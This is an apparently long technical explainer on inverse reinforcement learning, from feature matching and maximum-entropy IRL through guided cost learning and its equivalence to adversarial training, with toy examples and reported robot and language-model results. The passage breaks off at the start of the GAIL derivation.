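# Inverse reinforcement learning without an inner reinforcement-learning loop: learning the reward and the policy together

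## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why was it slow?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function that explains an agent's recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and uses trial and error to find behaviour that earns a high total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named two uses for IRL: learning a skill from someone who already has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

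Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Even a good driver cannot state the exact weight of each consideration, so engineers tend to adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right, which is much harder than having someone drive for two minutes while a computer records.

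### States, policies and occupancy

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the starting state, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted total $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. In IRL, the reward is not given. The agent being trained, called the learner, instead has demonstrations, which are trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an agent called the expert.

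As a toy example, a robot lives in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. It has two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen immediately and stays there forever. If the true reward is 1 for every step that begins in the kitchen, the expert's return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

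$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 at the steps on which the pair occurs and 0 at all others.

For this expert, the occupancy measure is 1 for moving out of the hall, 9 for staying in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. Expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward, even an unknown one. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) also rely on the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its total over the actions in $s$ recovers that policy.

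### Copying the actions, and what goes wrong

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, does not learn a reward. It fits a classifier or regressor to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, and it needs no access to the environment. However, the learner's own actions determine which states come next. After one mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

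*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard bound on how much a learner's total cost can exceed the expert's. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the excess over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Roughly, there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and one mistake can raise the cost of up to $T$ later steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, a learner that recovered instantly would take about one bad step, but the bound allows all 100 to be bad. On some problems, the excess cost does grow quadratically with $T$.

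The quadratic dependence on the horizon, long the main argument against cloning, is a weaker objection than it looked. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions. They assumed a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and one set of parameters for all time steps. Under these assumptions, the shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon, and it does not grow at all if the total reward per episode has a fixed range. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. For stochastic experts, the quadratic dependence can still be unavoidable.

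Continuous actions, such as motor torques, are harder to clone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that cloning with simple policies can suffer errors exponential in the horizon, even in control systems that look benign. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Richer policy classes and expert data that spreads widely enough over the states both help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies executing several predicted actions before observing the state again, and collecting more exploratory data. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its errors did not blow up, so the exponential result shows what can happen and is not a reliable prediction for any particular robot. Still, a learner has the most to gain from practising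 in the environment when actions are continuous.

Ross and colleagues proposed a different solution, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert to be available during training, whereas IRL needs only a fixed set of demonstrations and the ability to practise. A learned reward can score any state the learner reaches, so reinforcement learning on that reward can teach the learner to recover from mistakes.

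### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. In driving, a feature might be "has just hit another car" or "is in the right lane". A policy's feature expectations are its discounted feature totals, $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$, and its expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. For any weight vector of length at most 1,

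$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|,$$

where $\mu_E$ belongs to the expert. A learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's therefore earns nearly the expert's return, whatever the true weights are.

Their algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. At each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it runs reinforcement learning to optimality with the new weights, measures the feature expectations of the resulting policy and adds the policy to the list. At the end a person picks an acceptable policy, or the system mixes the policies at random in proportions that bring the mixture's feature expectations close to $\mu_E$. The number of rounds grows at most like $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The number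 of demonstrations that suffices also depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

In a 128-by-128 gridworld where 30% of moves failed, this method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than rules that copied actions. The comparison somewhat favors the IRL method, because it had an exact solver for the gridworld and the copying rules were crude by present standards (one acted at random in any state it had not seen). In a driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and after 30 rounds per style the learner reproduced each of them, at least by eye. For the style "hit as many other cars as possible", the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 for the learner. The reward weight on collisions was +0.234 for this style and −0.077 for the careful style. These weights make sense, although the theory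 guarantees only that the learner matches the expert's performance, not that it recovers the true reward.

### Many policies fit the data, and many rewards fit a policy

Two policies can have the same feature counts and still behave very differently. In the flat example, with "is in the kitchen" as the only feature, an expert who switches rooms at every step has a discounted kitchen total of $0.9/(1-0.81)$, about 4.74. A learner who waits in the hall, moves to the kitchen with probability 0.1 at each step and then never leaves has the same total, $0.9/0.19$.

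Rewards are ambiguous too. The expert who settles in the kitchen is optimal for a reward of 1 per kitchen step, for a reward of 5, and for a reward of zero everywhere, since with zero reward every policy is optimal. A less obvious family comes from reward shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward the discounted difference

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

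where $s'$ is the next state. Along any trajectory these additions cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and no policy can change where it started. The ranking of policies stays the same. With a potential of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the rewards become:

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 9 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 0 |
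| Kitchen, move | 1 | −9 |

The original reward is positive for being in the kitchen, while the shaped reward is positive for walking through the door and negative for walking back. Starting from the hall, every policy earns the same return under both. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies and that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the MDP. The dynamics must stay the same, however. If the kitchen door is locked, the shaped reward table still gives 9 for every attempt to move, even though the agent can't enter the kitchen.

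Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that differences in scale and shaping between rewards can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy. They point to a worse ambiguity, in which two rewards agree on every state in the demonstrations but differ on a state the expert never visited, so the data cannot distinguish them.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

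Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the ambiguity over policies. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits to least beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

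Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and those with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated reward over all possible trajectories. Even the two-room flat has $2^{50}$ trajectories of 50 steps, about a quadrillion, which is too many to enumerate. Ziebart and colleagues avoided enumeration by using dynamic programming, which passes backwards through the states to compute action probabilities and then forwards to compute visit frequencies.

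They tested the method on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network with more than 300,000 states. To save time, they fitted the model over a restricted class of reasonably good paths. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gains are modest but statistically significant.

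The formula misleads when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer give the case of a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a penalty of 100. The 2008 model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select for a fee of $\log 2$, and can therefore favour the gamble. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it has seen so far. The resulting policy maximises expected return plus that entropy. It is the soft-optimal policy, and three equations define it:

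$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],\qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

These are the ordinary equations for optimal values, with a smoothed maximum instead of a hard one. An all-zero reward now predicts uniformly random actions, so it no longer explains every expert. Shaping the reward still can't be detected from behavior, because it lowers $Q$ and $V$ in a state by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged.

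### The gradient, and where the full solve comes in

The reward $r_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, which may be feature weights or neural network weights. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the $\theta$ for which the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. The derivation below follows Gleave and Toyer.

Apart from terms for the dynamics, which do not depend on $\theta$, the discounted log-likelihood of a demonstration is $\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$. Each log-probability equals $Q_\theta - V_\theta$. Substituting the definition of $Q_\theta$ gives

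$$\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)\big).$$

(This puts the value of the state that actually came next in place of its expectation, which is harmless with enough demonstrations.) The $V_\theta$ terms cancel in pairs, as the potentials did in shaping, and only the one at the start survives. Averaged over the demonstrations, the objective is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s_0)\right] + \text{const}.$$

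It remains to differentiate $V_\theta$. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average, and here the weights are exactly the action probabilities of $\pi_\theta$. So $\nabla V_\theta(s)$ is the average, over actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$, of $\nabla r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\nabla V_\theta(s')$. Applying the same rule at $s'$, and at every state after it, yields

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

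Each gradient step raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the soft-optimal learner goes. If the reward is linear in features, the gradient depends on the expert's and the learner's average feature counts, and it is zero when they match.

The expert average can be computed directly from the recorded demonstrations. The learner average is over trajectories of $\pi_\theta$, the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and the only general way to get that policy is to solve the reinforcement-learning problem. Using a policy that is still in training can give a badly wrong gradient estimate. For example, the shuttling expert has a kitchen total of 4.74. If the reward is $\theta$ per kitchen step, then at $\theta = 0$ the soft-optimal policy chooses uniformly at random at each step and has a kitchen total of 4.5, so the gradient is +0.24 and $\theta$ should rise slightly.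 A partly trained policy that stayed in the kitchen would have a total of 9, giving an estimate of −4.26, which has the wrong sign.

The classical algorithm therefore consists of two nested loops:

```
choose initial reward parameters θ
repeat                                  (outer loop: the reward)
    repeat                              (inner loop: the policy)
        improve π under the reward r_θ
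    until π is soft-optimal for r_θ
    learner average ← average of Σ γ^t ∇r_θ over trajectories of π
    expert average  ← the same average over the demonstrations
    θ ← θ + step size × (expert average − learner average)
until the two averages agree
```

In a hypothetical example, the outer loop needs 500 reward updates and each full solve takes 1 million environment steps, where a step is one action and its result, for a total of 500 million steps. If a joint run, in which reward and policy change together, finished in 3 million steps, the nested version would need about 167 times as many. In a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second, the nested version would take nearly six days and the joint run 50 minutes. On a physical robot at 10 steps a second, the nested version would take about 19 months and the joint run three and a half days.

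The early applications avoided this problem because they could plan with a model. The Pittsburgh road map was known, so each solve meant sweeping through a table, with no driving. Abbeel and Ng likewise solved a discretised version of their simulator, and needed only 30 rounds. The computation becomes impractical when the dynamics are unknown or there are too many states to list, because each solve is then a separate reinforcement-learning run. Ho and Ermon called many IRL algorithms "extremely expensive to run" for this reason. They also identified the nested scheme as dual ascent, a standard method from constrained optimisation. The constraint is that the learner's occupancy measure must equal the expert's, and the reward acts as the Lagrange multipliers that weight the mismatches. Dual ascent solves the whole problem with the reward fixed, adjusts the reward slightly and solves again,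 which is sensible only when each solve takes little compute.

Starting each solve from the previous policy instead of from scratch can save a lot of computation when the reward has barely changed. But the inner loop still runs to convergence every time, and much of that computation refines a policy that the next reward update will make obsolete.

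## How can the reward be updated while the policy is still learning?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the inner loop only to compute the learner average in the gradient. Importance sampling can estimate that average from the trajectories of a policy other than the soft-optimal one, so in principle there is no need to solve the full reinforcement-learning problem for each reward update.

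### Reusing one batch of trajectories

Write $r_\theta(\tau)$ for the total reward along a trajectory $\tau$ of fixed length, without discounting, and suppose that a sampling distribution $q$ produces $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$. The partition function is then an average over samples from $q$:

$$Z = \sum_\tau e^{r_\theta(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

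Dividing by $q(\tau)$ compensates for how often $q$ produces each trajectory. The ratio in the brackets is the importance weight $w(\tau)$, and the learner average in the gradient becomes an average weighted by $w(\tau)$. When the reward changes, we can keep the same trajectories and recompute only the weights.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) built an IRL method on this idea in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts to within a tolerance, they choose the one closest to the distribution $Q$ of a baseline policy, as measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). The solution is $P(\tau)\propto Q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$, where $f(\tau)$ holds the feature totals of the trajectory.

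$Q$ contains the environment's transition probabilities, which the algorithm does not know. But any policy that runs in the same environment has the same transition probabilities in its own trajectory distribution, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Here $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the products of the action probabilities under the baseline policy and the sampling policy, so the method needs no model of the dynamics.

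In a simulated car race with 5,100 states, Boularias and colleagues used ten demonstrations and a uniformly random sampling policy to learn a reward whose optimal policy drove almost as well as the expert. They computed that policy with the true dynamics to test the reward separately from the policy learning. They also simulated ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, using ten motion-captured human throws as demonstrations. Policy search on the learned reward reached a 100% catch rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories, but the result is less impressive because one of the hand-made features was "the ball is in the cup".

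A fixed $q$ may never produce the trajectories that contribute most to $Z$. Suppose episodes in the two-room flat last 10 steps and start in the hall, and each step that begins in the kitchen earns a reward of 3. Going straight to the kitchen and staying until the last step earns 27, and trajectories of this kind make up about 65% of $Z$. A uniformly random policy produces one of them once in 512 attempts on average, so a batch of 100 samples has an 82% chance of containing none. Every trajectory in such a batch has at most 8 kitchen steps, while the expert's has 9. The estimated gradient for the kitchen reward can then never fall below +1, so the algorithm would raise the reward forever. The true gradient is +0.43 and shrinks towards zero as the reward rises. With 50-step episodes, the random policy would go straight to the kitchen and stay there about once in 560 trillion attempts.

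Sampling near the demonstrations helps, but it leaves the reward unconstrained elsewhere. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still describes finding a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key challenge for such methods.

### Guided cost learning

The best sampling distribution for estimating $Z$ is proportional to $e^{r_\theta(\tau)}$. Every trajectory then has the same weight, $Z$ itself, and the estimate has no variance. This distribution is the maximum-entropy model, so the ideal sampler is the soft-optimal policy that the inner loop was computing. The sampler does not have to be ideal, because a partly trained policy already visits many of the important trajectories and the weights correct for the remaining difference.

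Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improve the sampling policy a little after each change to the reward. (They learn a cost, which is the negative of the reward.) In outline:

```
choose initial reward parameters θ
q_1 ← a random controller, or one fitted to the demonstrations
S ← empty set
for k = 1, 2, ...                       (outer loop: the policy)
    run q_k for a few trajectories and add them to S
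    repeat for a set number of steps    (inner loop: the reward)
        draw a batch of demonstrations and a batch from S
        add the demonstrations to the batch from S
        move θ along the weighted gradient
    q_(k+1) ← one limited improvement of q_k under r_θ
return θ and the final controller
```

Guided cost learning reverses the nesting of loops in the classical algorithm by updating the reward inside a single policy search. The reward updates use only stored trajectories, so a robot does not have to move during them. The method needs roughly as many robot trials as one reinforcement-learning run.

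With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $M$ samples $\tau_j$, the reward update increases the estimated log-likelihood

$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_i r_\theta(\tau_i) - \log\frac1M\sum_j\frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{\bar q(\tau_j)},$$

whose gradient is

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_i\nabla r_\theta(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\nabla r_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{\bar q(\tau_j)}.$$

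The samples come from every controller so far, so $\bar q$ is the average of the densities of all those controllers.

The weights correct the wrong-sign problem that a half-trained policy can cause. Suppose the kitchen reward is still zero, so the soft-optimal policy is uniformly random, but the current policy chooses the kitchen at 90% of steps. An unweighted average would greatly overstate the time the soft-optimal policy spends there. Dividing by $\bar q$ gives each hall step nine times the weight of a kitchen step, which restores the even split. Weighting cannot fix the problem if the current policy never visits the hall.

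Adding the demonstrations to the sample batch addresses the runaway reward. Finn and colleagues found that without them, the objective can become unbounded when batches are small, "and frequently does in practice". In the flat example, including a demonstration with 9 kitchen steps lets the weighted average reach 9, so the gradient can shrink to zero. The demonstrations also need a density, but the expert's is unknown, so the method fits a single Gaussian to them.

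The policy step uses a simple kind of controller, in which the action at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. The algorithm fits a linear model of the dynamics to the recent trajectories, then computes a better controller for that model. Because the model holds only near the data, the step maximises expected reward plus entropy subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_k)\le\epsilon,$$

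which keeps the new trajectory distribution close to the old one. The limit also prevents the policy from committing to a poor early reward. *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, the source of the rule for choosing $\epsilon$, makes the computation cheap. As *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015) describes it, the solver attaches a price to the constraint, solves the resulting linear control problem by dynamic programming, and adjusts the price until the constraint holds, which can take as few as three to five rounds. These rounds use the fitted model and no additional robot trials.

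Gleave and Toyer likewise note that a few reinforcement-learning steps per reward update can be enough, because importance sampling does not require an optimal policy. They add that guided cost learning needed several other tricks to work.

Finn and colleagues tested some of these ingredients on a simulated point mass, where they knew the distribution that generated the 40 demonstrations. The full method reached a KL divergence of 272.71 from the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps, or 230.66 when they supplied the true density of the demonstrations. Estimating that density with a fitted Gaussian therefore did little harm here, though the true distributions were themselves Gaussian. Without importance weights, the learner found about the right average path but with far too much variation around it, and without the entropy term it found a similar path with no variation at all.

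The logarithm of a sum in $\hat L$ still prevents the objective from splitting into a separate term for each demonstration. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loss with an upper bound that does split, assuming that the cost and the sampling density stay within fixed bounds. The algorithm can then update the reward and the policy after each new demonstration, which is useful when the learner must respond to an opponent whose behaviour arrives as a stream.

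### Results in simulation and on a robot

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and with path integral IRL, which samples near the demonstrations. All three methods used neural-network rewards with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and no hand-made features. The simulated tasks were steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 0.1 metres deep with a seven-joint arm. Guided cost learning, which collected five trajectories per policy step, generally learned more complex tasks than the other two methods could. Giving those methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution as before.

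Adaptive sampling was only one reason for the success. The training objective also included a penalty on abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory, and another that favored rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration. Without the first penalty, the learned motions failed to insert the peg. The second relies on the assumption that a good demonstration makes steady progress towards a goal, which is reasonable for inserting a peg but less so for driving or walking.

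The robot experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and controlled the motor torques of one arm. People provided 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the arm by hand. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A reward that the researchers wrote by hand had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to locate the target cup. Each method started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

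| Task and reward model | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy from the joint run | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the raw state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

For the dish rack, the figures are the share of attempts that left an unbroken plate in the correct slot. For pouring, they are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

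The joint run needed 90 trajectories for the dish task and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. Each trajectory lasted five seconds, so the dish task took seven and a half minutes of robot motion, not counting resets. Relative entropy IRL had 100 trajectories for the dish task and 150 for each cup position, and needed more afterwards to train a policy on its reward. Two tasks on one robot are a small test, but the gaps between the methods are large. Both methods used the same kind of reward network, so the comparison is mostly between their sources of samples.

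The drop from 84.7% to 34% in pouring matters to anyone who wants the reward itself. The joint run shaped the reward only around the trajectories its own policy visited, so the reward was unreliable for a new policy starting elsewhere. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases. For a new cup position, they would rerun the joint procedure with the old demonstrations. This solves the imitation problem without finding out what the expert is optimising.

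### The same updates as a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Guided cost learning looks similar. The learner's policy is the generator, trajectories are the samples, and the expert's demonstrations are the real data. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that with one change to the discriminator the two procedures have the same updates.

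The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D(\tau))],$$

where $p$ is the expert's trajectory distribution and $q$ the learner's. For a single trajectory, the loss is smallest when $p/D = q/(1-D)$, so the best possible discriminator is $D^* = p/(p+q)$. An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole ratio, because nobody can compute the probability that an image generator assigns to a particular image. A policy does provide its action probabilities, so $q(\tau)$ is known. Only $p$ needs a model, and the maximum-entropy model $e^{r_\theta(\tau)}/Z$ is the natural choice:

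$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac1Z e^{r_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{r_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)},\qquad \log\frac{D_\theta}{1-D_\theta} = r_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau).$$

The second form makes only a small change to a standard binary classifier. It adds a trainable constant, $-\log Z$, to the classifier's input and subtracts a known quantity, $\log q(\tau)$. If the model gives a trajectory probability 0.3 and the learner produces it with probability 0.1, then $D = 0.75$. If the learner's probability rises to 0.3, $D$ falls to 0.5.

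For the proof, let $\mu = \frac12p+\frac12q$ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner samples, and let $\tilde\mu = \frac12\left(\frac1Ze^{r_\theta}+q\right)$ be its modelled density. Substituting $D_\theta$ into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_p[r_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu] + \text{const}.$$

**The normaliser.** $Z$ appears in the first term and inside $\tilde\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

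$$\frac1Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{r_\theta}}{Z^2\tilde\mu}\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{r_\theta}}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function $Z$, with samples from the mixture. The classifier's constant therefore estimates $Z$ when trained to its optimum.

**The reward gradient.** Differentiating the same loss with respect to $\theta$ gives

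$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{r_\theta}}{Z\tilde\mu}\nabla r_\theta\right].$$

The maximum-entropy loss is $-\mathbb{E}_p[r_\theta]+\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{r_\theta}/\tilde\mu]$. Its gradient, with $\tilde\mu$ held constant, is

$$-\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla r_\theta] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{r_\theta}\nabla r_\theta/\tilde\mu\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{r_\theta}/\tilde\mu\right]}.$$

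As shown above, the denominator equals $Z$, so the two gradients are identical and a gradient step that improves the classifier is also a step of maximum-entropy IRL.

**The generator's loss.** GANs commonly use either $\log(1-D)$ or $-\log D$ as the generator's loss. Taking their sum and substituting the log-odds formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D_\theta)-\log D_\theta] = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q].$$

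$\log Z$ is constant while the policy trains, and $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ is the entropy of the trajectory distribution. Minimising this loss therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is the policy step of guided cost learning.

The known density also explains why a reward remains after training. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half for every trajectory they produce, and an ordinary discriminator contains no further information about which of these is better. With the known density, $r_\theta(\tau)$ still equals $\log p(\tau)$ plus a constant. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain this difference in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the discriminator's preferences are the only training signal, any remaining preference pushes the generator away from the data, so there can be none at equilibrium. With a suitable objective, an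 entropy term counteracts this push and the preferences can remain. They also show that the optimal score is not unique for samples with zero probability under the data, so the reward is still ambiguous for behaviour that the expert never shows.

The equivalence holds only if the policy's density is computable, the constant $Z$ is optimal for the current reward, and the importance weights are treated as constants when taking the gradient. The derivation also uses the current model $e^{r_\theta}/Z$ to estimate the expert's density, whereas the robot experiments used a fitted Gaussian. The formulas assume deterministic dynamics. Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and cancel from the likelihood ratios, but this cancellation alone does not remove the bias towards lucky gambles that Gleave and Toyer describe. Matching gradients also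 do not prove that alternating the two updates converges.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues ran no experiment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the trajectory-level discriminator in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it learned very poorly, which they attributed to high variance. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If two 100-step trajectories have equal reward but the log-probabilities of their actions differ by 0.05 per step, their log-weights differ by 5, and one counts 148 times as much as the other. One or two trajectories can then carry most of the weight in a large batch.

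### Whole trajectories in language models

The trajectory-level approach is still used despite its variance problem. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighted gradient to language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the demonstrations are solutions written by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Appending a token is deterministic, so the assumption about dynamics holds exactly. The algorithm alternates between updating a reward for individual tokens and updating the policy.

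With joint training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 41.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and 39.8% on two coding benchmarks. The same reinforcement-learning method with only a reward for correct final answers reached 38.4% and 35.5%. Behavioural cloning reached 25.7% and 31.5%, below the untrained model in both cases. For a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, joint training took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning.

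These gains do not come from the learned reward alone, because the policy also received a reward for correct answers, which had ten times the weight of the learned reward in the 4-billion-parameter runs. Early runs were unstable, so when updating the reward, Wu and colleagues counted the learner's correct solutions as expert samples and kept only the failed ones as learner samples. This made training more stable and improved the final results, but the importance-sampling formula requires samples that represent the policy's full distribution, and the failed solutions alone do not. The change also requires a way to check answers, which a robot learning to pour almonds from demonstrations alone would not have.

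## Can the policy be learned by matching the expert's behaviour directly?

Discriminators that classify whole trajectories learn poorly, but imitation does not require classifying whole trajectories. An occupancy measure determines both the policy and its return under any reward, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert. Ho and Ermon used this fact to build generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose discriminator classifies one state-action pair at a time. They also proved that matching occupancy measures, in a sense made precise below, produces the same policy as running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

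### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

The proof starts from maximum-entropy IRL with no restriction on the form of the reward, so every state-action pair can have its own value. A finite set of demonstrations would overfit so flexible a reward, so Ho and Ermon subtract a convex penalty $\psi(r)$, known as a regulariser. Write $\langle\rho,r\rangle$ for the expected return $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)r(s,a)$ and $H(\pi)$ for the discounted entropy of the policy's action choices. IRL then looks for the reward that maximises

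$$\langle\rho_E,r\rangle - \max_\pi\big[\langle\rho_\pi,r\rangle + H(\pi)\big] - \psi(r).$$

The maximum over $\pi$ is the full solve. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward gives a policy, and that policy is the solution of

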